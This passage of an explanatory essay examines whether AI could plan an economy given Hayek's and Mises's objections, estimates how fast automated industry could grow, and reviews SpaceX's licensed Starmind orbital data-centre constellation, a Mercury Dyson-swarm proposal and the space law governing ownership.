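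In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling distinguishes computation, which processes data, from economic calculation, which compares what people would have to give up under each option. She argues that this comparison depends on people's own judgements, which data capture only incompletely. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* similarly argues that language models learn from data that markets produced but cannot supply the valuations that only competitive bidding reveals.

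The model is vulnerable to this objection because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig measure everything the parties produce as a single value that they can add up and divide. That is reasonable for a wind farm, because the market puts a price on its power. Applied to an economy with no markets, the model assumes a common measure of value, which Mises said such an economy would lack. Kiesling's conclusion that AI cannot calculate without human input is less of a problem for an energy planner, because people can provide some of that input outside markets, for example when a legislature sets a carbon cap.

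Daron Acemoglu made two further objections in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. One concerns motives. Acemoglu wrote that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible. Bad calculation therefore did not cause the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, in which five million people died. In the model, the parties choose the owner together and share the proceeds by a fixed rule. Ukrainian farmers had neither protection, so passing the 1 + 3α test would not justify trusting a headquarters that can take any amount.

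Acemoglu's other objection is that people keep creating knowledge as circumstances change. The model partly addresses this, because managers who expect a reward make the effort to learn, but it has only one round. Once headquarters has recorded what a manager knows about gearboxes, the manager is easier to replace and has less to gain from studying the next type of turbine. The manager may also withhold information from the start or report something false. Shalizi raises the same worry about Cybersyn, where factory managers could have altered their figures to hide problems or get easier targets.

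A later model suggests that AI could reduce learning more widely. neosimbionte's *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge* summarises the model, which comes from a February 2026 paper by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. In it, people who work to solve their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI advice becomes good enough, people make less effort and this shared knowledge can shrink. An AI planner that relied on engineers' experience could slowly reduce the knowledge it depends on.

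### Where the objection starts to matter in energy

Grids already have central planners, for reasons the model captures well. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and a change at one power station alters flows on distant lines, so λ is high. A large power station can sell very little without the grid, so α is low.

Yet grid operators such as CAISO schedule power stations they do not own. Owners submit offers stating how much they will produce and at what price, and the operator's program picks the cheapest combination that the lines can carry. An offer can reflect the cost of fuel, a worn turbine or a shortage of staff, and the operator does not need to know which. A computer does the calculation, as Lange proposed, but it relies on prices to convey what the owners know, which is the role Hayek described for them.

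A single project is also centrally planned. SunZia's developer decided where the line would go and what equipment it needed, but bought that equipment from companies that had other customers. Suppose one design for a power line needs 1,000 tonnes of copper and another needs 2,000 tonnes of aluminium. At $10,000 a tonne for copper and $2,500 for aluminium, the metal costs $10 million for the first design and $5 million for the second. An AI planner can use these prices to choose between the designs without knowing anything about mines or smelters.

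Hayek's objection starts to matter when a plan is large enough to move the prices it depends on. Imagine a national programme that needs 1,000 large transformers a year, when the factories that could supply them make 1,200 for all their customers. To get that many, the programme would have to outbid other buyers or persuade the factories to expand. How fast the factories could expand depends on how many skilled workers they can find and whether they believe the orders will last. Their managers know this better than any planner does and have a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. If the price doubled from, say, $5 million each today, the programme would spend $10 billion a year instead of $5 billion, and a plan with fewer transformers might have been cheaper.

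This is still manageable, because the planner can ask several manufacturers what they would charge for 200, 500 or 1,000 transformers and enter their answers into the optimiser. The problem becomes much harder if one planner also owns the factories, the steel mills, the copper mines and all the other businesses that use steel and copper, because nobody outside the plan would then be bidding for anything. The optimiser would still produce shadow prices, but they would be only as good as the planner's own estimates of what each factory could do, and there would be no outside offers to check them against. AI-directed industry of the kind Forethought describes would have this problem if a single planner ran it, but not if many competing firms each used AI.

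Even ERCOT, which runs a single grid, has had trouble gathering data scattered across its own departments. A planner for the whole economy would need accurate, current data from millions of organisations, many of which would benefit from distorting it.

Prices leave out some things that an energy planner should care about. Mises himself gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. The builder could count the lost tourists but not the lost beauty, which might still be a good reason not to build. SunZia's developer had to consider cranes, whose need for roosts isn't reflected in prices. No market offers a reliable price for electricity in 2060 either, so a planner choosing a dam has to rely on forecasts for most of the dam's life.

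Prices are still useful for checking a planner's model. If the model values one more transformer at $2 million but manufacturers are asking $5 million, someone should find out why. The model may have missed a shortage of skilled workers, or the manufacturers may be overcharging because they have few competitors. Either discovery could change the plan. A planner that owned all the manufacturers would have no independent prices to compare with its model.

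## How fast could AI-directed industry grow on Earth?

Some researchers think industry could grow far faster than it ever has if AI and robots replaced human workers and built more machines themselves. They call this an industrial explosion.

The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes AGI as AI that can do the work people can do at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI.

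### From better-run factories to robots that build robots

In a 2025 research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin with AI directing human workers. For instance, an AI could watch through a phone camera and tell each worker what to do next. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots. Eventually, very small machines would assemble products almost atom by atom.

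Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. Workers would become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Bringing ordinary firms up to the standard of the best would triple output. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Together, 2 × 3 × 2 gives 12, which they round to 10.

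The factor of 3 looks too high. In the third part of the technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close roughly a third of that gap, which would raise output by only about 15%. The factors also overlap, because some firms do well partly by hiring better workers. Doubling the number of workers would also require more machines and steel.

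Once robots do the physical work, their numbers can compound. Davidson and Hadshar use two rough methods to estimate that the first doubling would take about a year. The first uses American manufacturers, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. They could in principle reproduce their capital in about two years, and better management by AI might halve that. The second starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Having to build new factories raises this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one.

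Elsewhere the note gives the figure as "a few years", which shows how loose the estimate is. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

They expect growth to speed up as factories learn to make robots more cheaply. They suggest doubling times of days or weeks as an upper limit on the speed of growth, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison is weak because rats eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas self-copying machines would have to mine their own ore and make their own chips.

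### The fastest an economy can copy itself

Binder's estimate uses better data. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. An entry for aluminium might show the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of metal. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest growth rate of an economy described this way if it reinvests everything it makes.

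A simple model economy has two industries, machine-building and electricity, and one kind of machine that can work in either. Each year, a machine in a factory uses one unit of electricity to build one new machine, while a machine in a power station generates two units. Nothing wears out, and nobody consumes anything. The economy starts with 100 machines.

| Machines in factories | Machines in power stations | Electricity (units a year) | New machines a year |
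|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 67 | 33 | about 67 | 67 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

With 50 machines in factories, half the electricity goes to waste. With 80, half the factories stand idle. The economy grows fastest with two thirds of its machines in factories. If a factory machine builds a machines a year, each new machine takes e units of electricity, and a power-station machine generates p units a year, the maximum growth rate g follows from

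1/g = 1/a + e/p

The right-hand side is the number of machines needed to build one new machine a year. In this example, that is one machine in a factory and half of one in a power station, so g is 1/1.5, or 67% a year. With continuous growth, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or just over a year. If people took half the new machines for their own use, the doubling time would be just over two years. If instead power-station machines generated only one unit each, it would be about 1.4 years.

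For a real economy, the calculation needs a row and a column for every industry:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output. A gives the inputs that production uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output. The maximum growth rate is the g at which every industry can grow at the same rate with no output left over.

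### Binder's figures for the United States

Using the US government's tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year without any new technology. If it reinvested only half its output, output would double every 20 months. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies a coarser version of this calculation, which assumes labour is free, to other rich countries. The doubling times run from 1.0 to 1.8 years, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data look unreliable.

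Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories are useless without workers to run them. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

In the technical series, the estimate lengthens as Binder adds realistic costs. These figures assume that plants run around the clock except during normal maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
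|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| Robots and computer chips at expected prices | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months |
| Consumption of a little under half of output | 26 months |

The last figure is longer than the 20 months in Binder's article, which seems to leave out the delays and the costlier mining. The article also plays down the price of robots and chips. In the technical version, the time rises from 11 months to 18 if robot bodies cost ten times as much as expected and ten times as much computing is needed.

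All these rates describe an economy that already makes the goods it needs to grow this fast, with construction and machinery accounting for more than a third of output, compared with about 6% in America now. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change from today's economy. In the model, machinery and metals double within months, but electricity takes about four years to double and about two more to double again, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. With a one-year construction delay and 30% of output reinvested, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

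To get these times, Binder assumes a planner who chooses every investment in the country and knows what each industry can produce. Mises and Hayek denied that anyone could know this. Competing firms could expand industry without such a planner, but they would make more false starts, so the four-year estimate is optimistic in this respect.

Binder is deliberately cautious about technology. The 2017 factories suited expensive human workers and would suit robots badly. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne of steel, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap. Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months after allowing for changes like this and for removing offices and other things only human workers need.

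### Construction time and permits

Machines and materials produce nothing while they sit in a half-built factory. If an economy would grow at rate r without delays, a delay of T years reduces its growth rate to the g that solves

g = r e^(−gT)

In the two-industry economy, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from just over a year to about 1.3 years, and a two-year delay lengthens it to about two years. Binder's full model is less sensitive to delays, because only buildings take that long. A two-year delay for buildings alone raises the doubling time from 11 months to 17. This delay corresponds to about four years of construction, since builders install materials gradually and the average beam or pipe waits only half the total time. By comparison, Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

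Permits are a much bigger gap in the argument. For the four-to-eight-month estimate, Binder assumes that AGI eliminates all the time spent on regulation. SunZia's developers spent far longer preparing the project than building it. A developer can apply for permits early, without tying up any machines, but fast growth makes this hard. If the economy doubled every year and a power line took five years to approve, developers would have to apply now for the lines needed by an economy 32 times as large. Officials would have to approve them before anyone could see the demand.

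Binder replies that regulation will slow growth but probably not stop it. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to a neighboring state, and if the United States bans them, China will gain a larger industrial base. This argument is persuasive for robot factories, which can be built almost anywhere, but less so for copper mines, which must be built at copper deposits, and transmission lines, which must cross the land between the places they connect. Local opposition could therefore delay energy and materials projects even in a country that welcomed robots.

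The same estimate leaves out the queues for transformers, turbines and aircraft, because they reflect the number of orders rather than how long each machine takes to build. That is reasonable once the economy has enough factories, but in the first few years buyers would still have to wait. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a similar worry about advanced computer chips, whose factories are complex and slow to expand. Binder doubted that chips would hold back growth, since they are a small share of the capital required, but had not studied the question in detail. An industry-wide average can easily miss a shortage of one machine that everybody needs.

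Companies may also take years to adopt AGI. Binder accepts this but considers a delay of a few years unimportant when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

### Ore, oil and electricity

Copper shows how faster growth would use up good ore. Mined copper ore contained about 2% metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, mines would need about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne of copper. By then the ore would be close to 0.1% copper. Below that level the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

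Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital, the economy would take only about two weeks longer to double. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, and both aluminium and iron are plentiful.

The time a project takes may matter more than the money it needs. KoBold's Zambian copper mine will take about a decade to open, even if all goes to plan. An economy that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Robots could dig a mine faster than people do, but we can't tell from the 2017 tables how much faster.

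Oil is the only resource that Binder expects to run short. People have already extracted about half of the 3,100 billion barrels recoverable with current technology. Building an economy five times as large with today's methods would take another 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, which is more than remains. Gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning them on that scale would greatly damage the climate.

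An economy without fossil fuels would grow more slowly because solar farms, batteries and nuclear plants need more capital per unit of energy. At today's costs, Binder expects a doubling time closer to two years than one. At the costs projected for 2030, the doubling time would be about 18 months with solar power and batteries, or 17 months with nuclear power.

The solar estimate includes only four hours of storage. A reader objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. The region in the earlier worked example needed a battery that lasted 12 hours, and getting through a cloudy winter week would take more. Solar-powered factories could shut down at night instead, but leaving their machines idle for that long would also slow growth.

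### Why most economists expect slower growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The economists still forecast growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050, a rate that doubles an economy in 20 years. Their general forecasts were even lower, and they explained these by citing slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks, population trends, policy responses and the record of earlier technologies. The paper's scenario is weaker than Binder's because it leaves some tasks for people.

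Those remaining tasks are at the centre of the argument by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call them weak links. An architect's office with an unlimited supply of free drawings still can't finish more houses than its builders can build. If tasks that make up a share s of costs become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

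where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Mental work that a person could do at a computer accounts for about a third of American output, so automating all of it would raise output by less than 20%.

Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. The formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain in the same case, largely because it keeps the number of people doing the remaining tasks fixed. Binder's figure is a better guide to what is possible after everyone has retrained, but the formula may be closer in the first years, since an accountant who loses a job to AI would need time to train as an electrician.

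After a 20-fold expansion, the remaining tasks would still limit growth unless they had been automated by then. Binder thinks they probably would have been, but the input-output tables cannot support that forecast about technology. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links have been eliminated, which delays the large gains.

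If automation continues at its historical pace, Jones and Tonetti project economic growth of 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, they project that growth will near 10% by 2040 and then explode before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Both projections depend on shaky data, because they had ChatGPT estimate how many tasks industries automated each year. When they halved its estimates, the minimum gap between machines' and people's yearly improvement fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

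The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Jones and Tonetti project GDP, which includes kindergartens and care for people with dementia. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. The number of factories could double in a year while GDP grew much less, because building factories does not depend on services like childcare. But Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may resist automation also include rewiring a renovated building. If robots remained unable to do jobs like that, the number of factories would grow more slowly too.

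Some criticisms don't address Binder's argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticizes earlier forecasts based on endogenous growth theory, in which research drives growth, but Binder's calculation doesn't rely on research. Karger and colleagues describe a 2024 estimate by Acemoglu that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That estimate covers what AI could realistically do in the near term, so it is weak evidence about an economy with AGI.

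### Waste heat

Even with unlimited ore and official approval, heat would eventually limit growth on Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, which hardly affects the climate. A hundred times as much would be about 4 watts, roughly the same as the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy that doubled every year would reach that level in under seven years, and one that doubled every two years would reach it in about 13.

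This limit applies to nuclear power, including fusion, as well as to fossil fuels. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they need room. Forethought's note describes a scenario in which 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet powers 100 trillion humanoid robots, at 100 watts each. Panels that convert a fifth of the light falling on them would have to cover an area larger than all the world's land to supply that much power. More efficient machines would produce more with the same energy, but otherwise further growth would have to happen in space.

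### Possible growth and chosen growth

Binder's calculation shows how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners wanted it to, but not whether they would want it to. One reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that countries might build weapons instead, since an arms race can absorb any amount of output.

Binder also expects competition to push growth up. Suppose two countries start at the same size and can grow by 80% a year if they reinvest everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will be more than twice as large after two years. Binder concludes that even if most governments refused, "someone would say yes." The input-output tables provide no evidence for this political prediction. A reader who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an explosion is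 possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

In Binder's model, electricity doubles in under six years even if people consume 80% of output, roughly as Americans do now, though this estimate leaves out construction delays. Growing at full speed would require people to keep their consumption at today's level while investment passed 60% of output by the second year and approached 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for that long.

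## What is planned in space, and who may license or own it?

The largest space energy project that any government has approved is Starmind, a plan by Elon Musk's SpaceX to put as many as one million solar-powered computing satellites into Earth orbit. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial use of radio frequencies, approved it on 25 November 2026. SpaceX has not launched any of them yet. Proposals to take apart a whole planet to collect most of the Sun's light exist only on paper.

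### A million computers in orbit

Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Its solar panels would supply up to 250 kilowatts to a rack of computers. It would send the results by laser to SpaceX's existing Starlink internet satellites, which would relay them to the ground.

SpaceX called the project the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses its star's entire output (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). One million satellites at 250 kilowatts each would produce 250 gigawatts, about 11 times the capacity of the Three Gorges dam and a little over 1% of the power the world uses. That is less than a million-billionth of the Sun's output and would have to double about 50 times to match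 it. Actual output would be lower, because roughly half the satellites would spend up to a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow.

Cooling is harder than it sounds. Space is cold, but it has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface of area A at absolute temperature T radiates

P = εσAT⁴

where σ is a physical constant and ε is about 0.9 for a good radiator. New Atlas gives the radiators an area of 110 square metres. SpaceX's first design has 120 kilowatts of computing equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. If both faces of the radiators emit heat, they could get rid of 120 kilowatts at about 48°C, which is reasonable for liquid-cooled chips. At 250 kilowatts they would have to run at about 113°C, which is too hot for most chips. The design therefore looks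 workable at 120 kilowatts, though the radiators would run somewhat hotter in practice because they also absorb heat from the Earth.

Google is trying the same idea on a much smaller scale. In October 2026, its Project Suncatcher launched a test satellite with four of the company's AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power, 1/250 of the peak power planned for one Starmind satellite. In Google's 2025 design, dozens of satellites would fly within about a kilometre of one another so that they could work together like racks in a data centre.

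### What SpaceX may do now

SpaceX had asked the FCC to exempt it from deployment deadlines, but the FCC set four. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that one satellite must be working by 25 November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX told investors in May that it might begin deployment in 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

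The last deadline would be very hard to meet. If SpaceX had only half its satellites in orbit in November 2038, it would need to launch another 684 every day for two years. Its new rocket, Starship, can carry 60 next-generation Starlink satellites. If it could carry as many Starmind satellites, which seems optimistic for craft this large, SpaceX would need more than 11 launches a day. If Starmind satellites lasted about five years, as Starlink's do, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, which would take about nine launches a day for as long as the system operated.

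SpaceX warned investors that the project relied on "unproven" technologies and might not be commercially viable, according to KSL's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers*. The FCC had required companies to post a surety bond, which they forfeited if they missed a deadline, to discourage them from collecting licences they might never use. In July 2026 it adopted rules that drop the bond for constellations licensed outside its processing rounds, in which companies apply together for the same frequencies, according to National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026). SpaceX had asked the FCC to consider its application outside such a round.

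The licence also covers less than the headlines suggest. The frequencies are for backup communication with the satellites, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres. To go higher, the company must apply again with a final plan, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

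That condition could apply to nearly the whole project. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) includes a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, all between 686 and 1,002 kilometres up. The approved orbits start at 500 kilometres, so SpaceX can begin lower down, but it would need a second approval before building anything like that layout.

### Collisions, telescopes and the air

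A satellite's height affects how long it stays in orbit after it fails. At 500 kilometres, air drag brings a dead satellite down within years. At 900 kilometres it may stay up for a century or more, and a collision could scatter fragments that hit other satellites.

Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, told the FCC that Starmind would form a "wall of satellites" in the way of other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that its system would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. That figure is correct if each of the layout's 1,544 orbital paths is counted as a tube one kilometre wide. But satellites move at about 7.5 kilometres a second and their paths cross, so the share of space they fill at any moment is a poor measure of the risk. In each of 44 paths, more than 11,000 satellites would follow one another about four kilometres, or roughly half a second,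 apart.

SpaceX's safety record is a better argument. The company reported only one inactive satellite in orbit among more than 10,000. At that rate, a constellation of a million would contain about 100 dead satellites at any time, compared with 10,000 at a failure rate of 1%. Starlink's record comes from lower orbits and smaller, simpler satellites, so the FCC had good reason to ask for another plan above 600 kilometres. SpaceX must also report every six months on close approaches, course changes and satellites that have stopped working, according to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026).

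Astronomers have less protection. The American Astronomical Society objected that the satellites would be bright, and that their waste heat would interfere with infrared telescopes and their radio emissions with radio telescopes. SpaceX aims to make them too faint for almost anyone to see with the naked eye, and has promised to coordinate with the National Science Foundation. The FCC considered this promise sufficient for optical astronomy. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026), the astronomers complained that the licence does not formally require coordination. They also pointed out that no other licensing agency can consider their concerns. Smith notes that the FCC regards effects on astronomy and the environment as outside its jurisdiction.

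Environmental groups argue that federal law required a review of the satellites' effects on the atmosphere and wildlife (Conley, 2026, *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center*). SpaceX replied that the law exempts activities whose effects fall entirely outside the United States, and that this covers satellites in orbit, including those on their way down. This is the company's weakest reply, because satellites that burn up leave metal particles in the upper atmosphere, and air moves across borders. SpaceX also promised to start with far fewer satellites and measure the effects before expanding, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with its argument that all the effects fall outside the country.

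The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had made his opinion clear long before the decision. On 11 March, 12 days before companies' final replies were due, he wrote on X that Amazon should concentrate on its own late satellites instead of petitioning against SpaceX. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Not Receptive to Amazon’s Petition to Deny SpaceX Application* (2026) quotes the post. Amazon was far behind, with about 212 of its planned 3,232 satellites in orbit, but its complaint that SpaceX had left out basic information deserved an answer on its merits.

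### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for a Dyson swarm is much more ambitious and would turn the planet Mercury into solar collectors. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University, proposed it in *Eternity in Six Hours*, a 2013 paper on whether a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies. They found that launching the probes would take about six hours of the Sun's output, which the swarm would collect.

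Mercury has plenty of metal, weak gravity and no air, and sunlight there is nearly seven times as strong as on Earth. Machines would first set up one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. The panels would power mines and refineries, and electromagnetic launchers would throw the refined material into space. Factories would turn it into thin collectors orbiting the Sun, which would beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining.

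Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that

- the collectors convert a third of the sunlight they receive
- a tenth of that energy goes into launching material
- half of Mercury's material is usable
- each load takes five years to become a working collector.

They calculated that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of it leaving in the last four.

A rough calculation shows why the time is so short. A square kilometre of collector near Mercury receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and converts 3 gigawatts into usable power, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes into launching material. Taking the planet apart requires about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or an average of 5.4 million joules per kilogram, so 0.3 gigawatts can launch about 1.8 million tonnes a year. If half of Mercury were spread over a sphere around the Sun at the planet's distance, each square metre would weigh about 4 kilograms, as much as a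 sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. At that weight, a year's launches make about 225 square kilometres of new collector.

Each square kilometre of collectors therefore leads to another 225 every year, after a five-year wait. With r = 225 and T = 5, the formula for construction delays, g = r e^(−gT), gives a growth rate of about 1.07 a year, so the collectors' area doubles about every eight months. Covering the sphere takes 55 doublings, or about 36 years. The digging ends after about 31 years, five years before the last collectors start work.

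The result is far more sensitive to some assumptions than to others:

| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to use up Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 months | about 31 years |
| Launchers send up a tenth as much | 1 year | about 50 years |
| Collectors take 20 years to start work | 2 years | about 100 years |

Halving the size of the swarm, by contrast, saves only one doubling, or eight months.

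The calculation also leaves out most of what a factory needs, such as mining machines, refineries, launchers and computer chips, and treats energy for launching as the only thing in short supply. Binder's automated American economy would take about a year to double, even with every industry already in place and plenty of air and water. Machines on Mercury that started with one square kilometre of panels would be unlikely to double faster. Armstrong and Sandberg were asking what the laws of physics allow, and they assumed that machines can do any task that people can. Their figure of 31 years is a reasonable answer to that question, but a poor estimate of how long construction would take.

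### A plan written with language models

Project Dyson, a volunteer group, has used language models to plan a swarm that would cost $9.55 trillion over 280 years, or about $34 billion a year.

If the project needed the same 55 doublings, 280 years would allow about five years for each. The time allowed per doubling is the main difference between the two timetables. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that automated factories would start copying themselves almost at once, with no delays for parts, money or permission. A plan with a budget has to allow for such delays, and a slow start pushes back every later stage.

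The price is harder to believe than the timetable. At the $620 per kilowatt used for solar farms in the earlier example, $9.55 trillion would buy about 15 terawatts of panels on Earth. A swarm that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would collect 25 billion times as much power. The money could pay only for the beginning, and machines would have to build nearly all the rest using what they produced. Nobody knows what the first self-copying mine would cost, so a figure as exact as $9.55 trillion is false precision. A language model can easily produce a detailed budget for something nobody has built, and having a second model check it would add little if both were trained on the same books and articles.

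### Steps that nobody has demonstrated

Solar panels, laser links and computers already work in orbit, but SpaceX has yet to show that it can launch and cool so many computers at a price that competes with data centres on Earth.

A Dyson swarm needs much more new technology. No spacecraft has ever made a soft landing on Mercury. Robots have brought back only about 4 kilograms of rock and dust from all other worlds combined, while the first square kilometre of panels on Mercury would have to power the launch of 1.8 million tonnes in a year. An experiment on a NASA Mars rover made about 122 grams of oxygen from the planet's air, but nobody has refined metal from ore beyond Earth or used an electromagnetic launcher on another world. In 2023 researchers at the California Institute of Technology beamed a barely detectable amount of power from orbit to the ground. Nobody has built a factory that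 can make a complete copy of itself, even on Earth, where spare parts are easy to get.

The most useful next test would be to have a small group of machines on Earth or the Moon try to make as many of their own parts as possible from local rock. The share of parts they still had to import, by weight and by type, would be better evidence about the 31-year timetable than another calculation of Mercury's gravity. If they could make everything except chips, which are light, occasional deliveries from Earth might be enough for a long time.

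### Payload, pilot, designer or director

AI has a different job in each of these projects.

| Project | Status | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Starmind | Licensed, none launched | Runs on the satellites as a service for customers; automatic steering |
| Suncatcher | Test satellite in orbit | Runs on the satellite |
| Project Dyson | Volunteers' plan | Helped to design the project |
| Mercury swarm | Theoretical paper | Machines would direct and carry out the work |

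In the first two projects, AI is mainly what the satellites would carry, and people at SpaceX and Google decide how many to build and where to put them. Project Dyson's language models worked at the advise level, since nobody has to follow their plan. Only the Mercury swarm would put machines in charge of a whole industrial project.

Starmind would also need machines that act without approval. Starlink satellites already steer around other objects without waiting for a controller, and SpaceX plans to build on its existing system. The obstacle to human approval is the number of satellites. If each of a million satellites changed course once a month, controllers would have to approve 23 manoeuvres a minute, day and night. Distance is not an obstacle, because a radio signal takes only a few thousandths of a second to reach a satellite 700 kilometres up.

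A signal between Earth and Mercury takes 4 to 12 minutes each way, so an operator on Earth who saw a launcher overheating would be too late to save it. This delay is a good reason to let machines on Mercury handle repairs and traffic by themselves, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much of the planet to use, because people could easily wait half an hour, or even ten years, for that decision.

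### Who may permit it, and who may own it

Every country with a major space programme has joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article VI, governments are responsible for what their companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise it. A licence such as Starmind's is part of how the United States meets this duty. The article makes no exception for decisions by machines. If an American company sent an AI to Mercury and the AI decided to start digging somewhere new, the United States would be responsible even if no American had known about the decision. But continual supervision would be difficult if the machines doubled in number every eight months.

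Article II forbids countries to appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. A company therefore cannot get title to Mercury from its government. In its reply to the environmental groups, SpaceX cites the article as evidence that the United States has no jurisdiction over orbits. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, asked the FCC to state in the Starmind licence that it gives no rights to particular orbits. SpaceX called this a truism and said it had never claimed such rights. SpaceX may not need them, because a competitor would have to fit its satellites around the ones already there.

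Lawyers disagree about whether Article II also covers extracted material. Those who think such material is exempt often compare space with the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns the fish it catches. The comparison works well enough for a few tonnes of ice from the Moon. It does not work for Mercury, because a company could end up owning every kilogram of the planet without ever having claimed it, and a planet's material, unlike fish, does not replenish itself.

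The Moon Agreement of 1979, by contrast, declares that the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system, including Mercury, are the common heritage of mankind, and rules out ownership of resources still in the ground. Its members also agreed to set up an international system for sharing the benefits once mining becomes feasible. But fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China do not.

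A 2015 US law lets American citizens own, use and sell resources they obtain in space, but disclaims any American sovereignty over the places those resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, which now have more than 50 signatories. The signatories agree that extracting resources does not inherently count as national appropriation, and that countries may announce safety zones around their operations to prevent interference. The accords are not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has signed them. A safety zone around a mine the size of a continent would be hard to distinguish from a territorial claim, though one around a small mine seems harmless.

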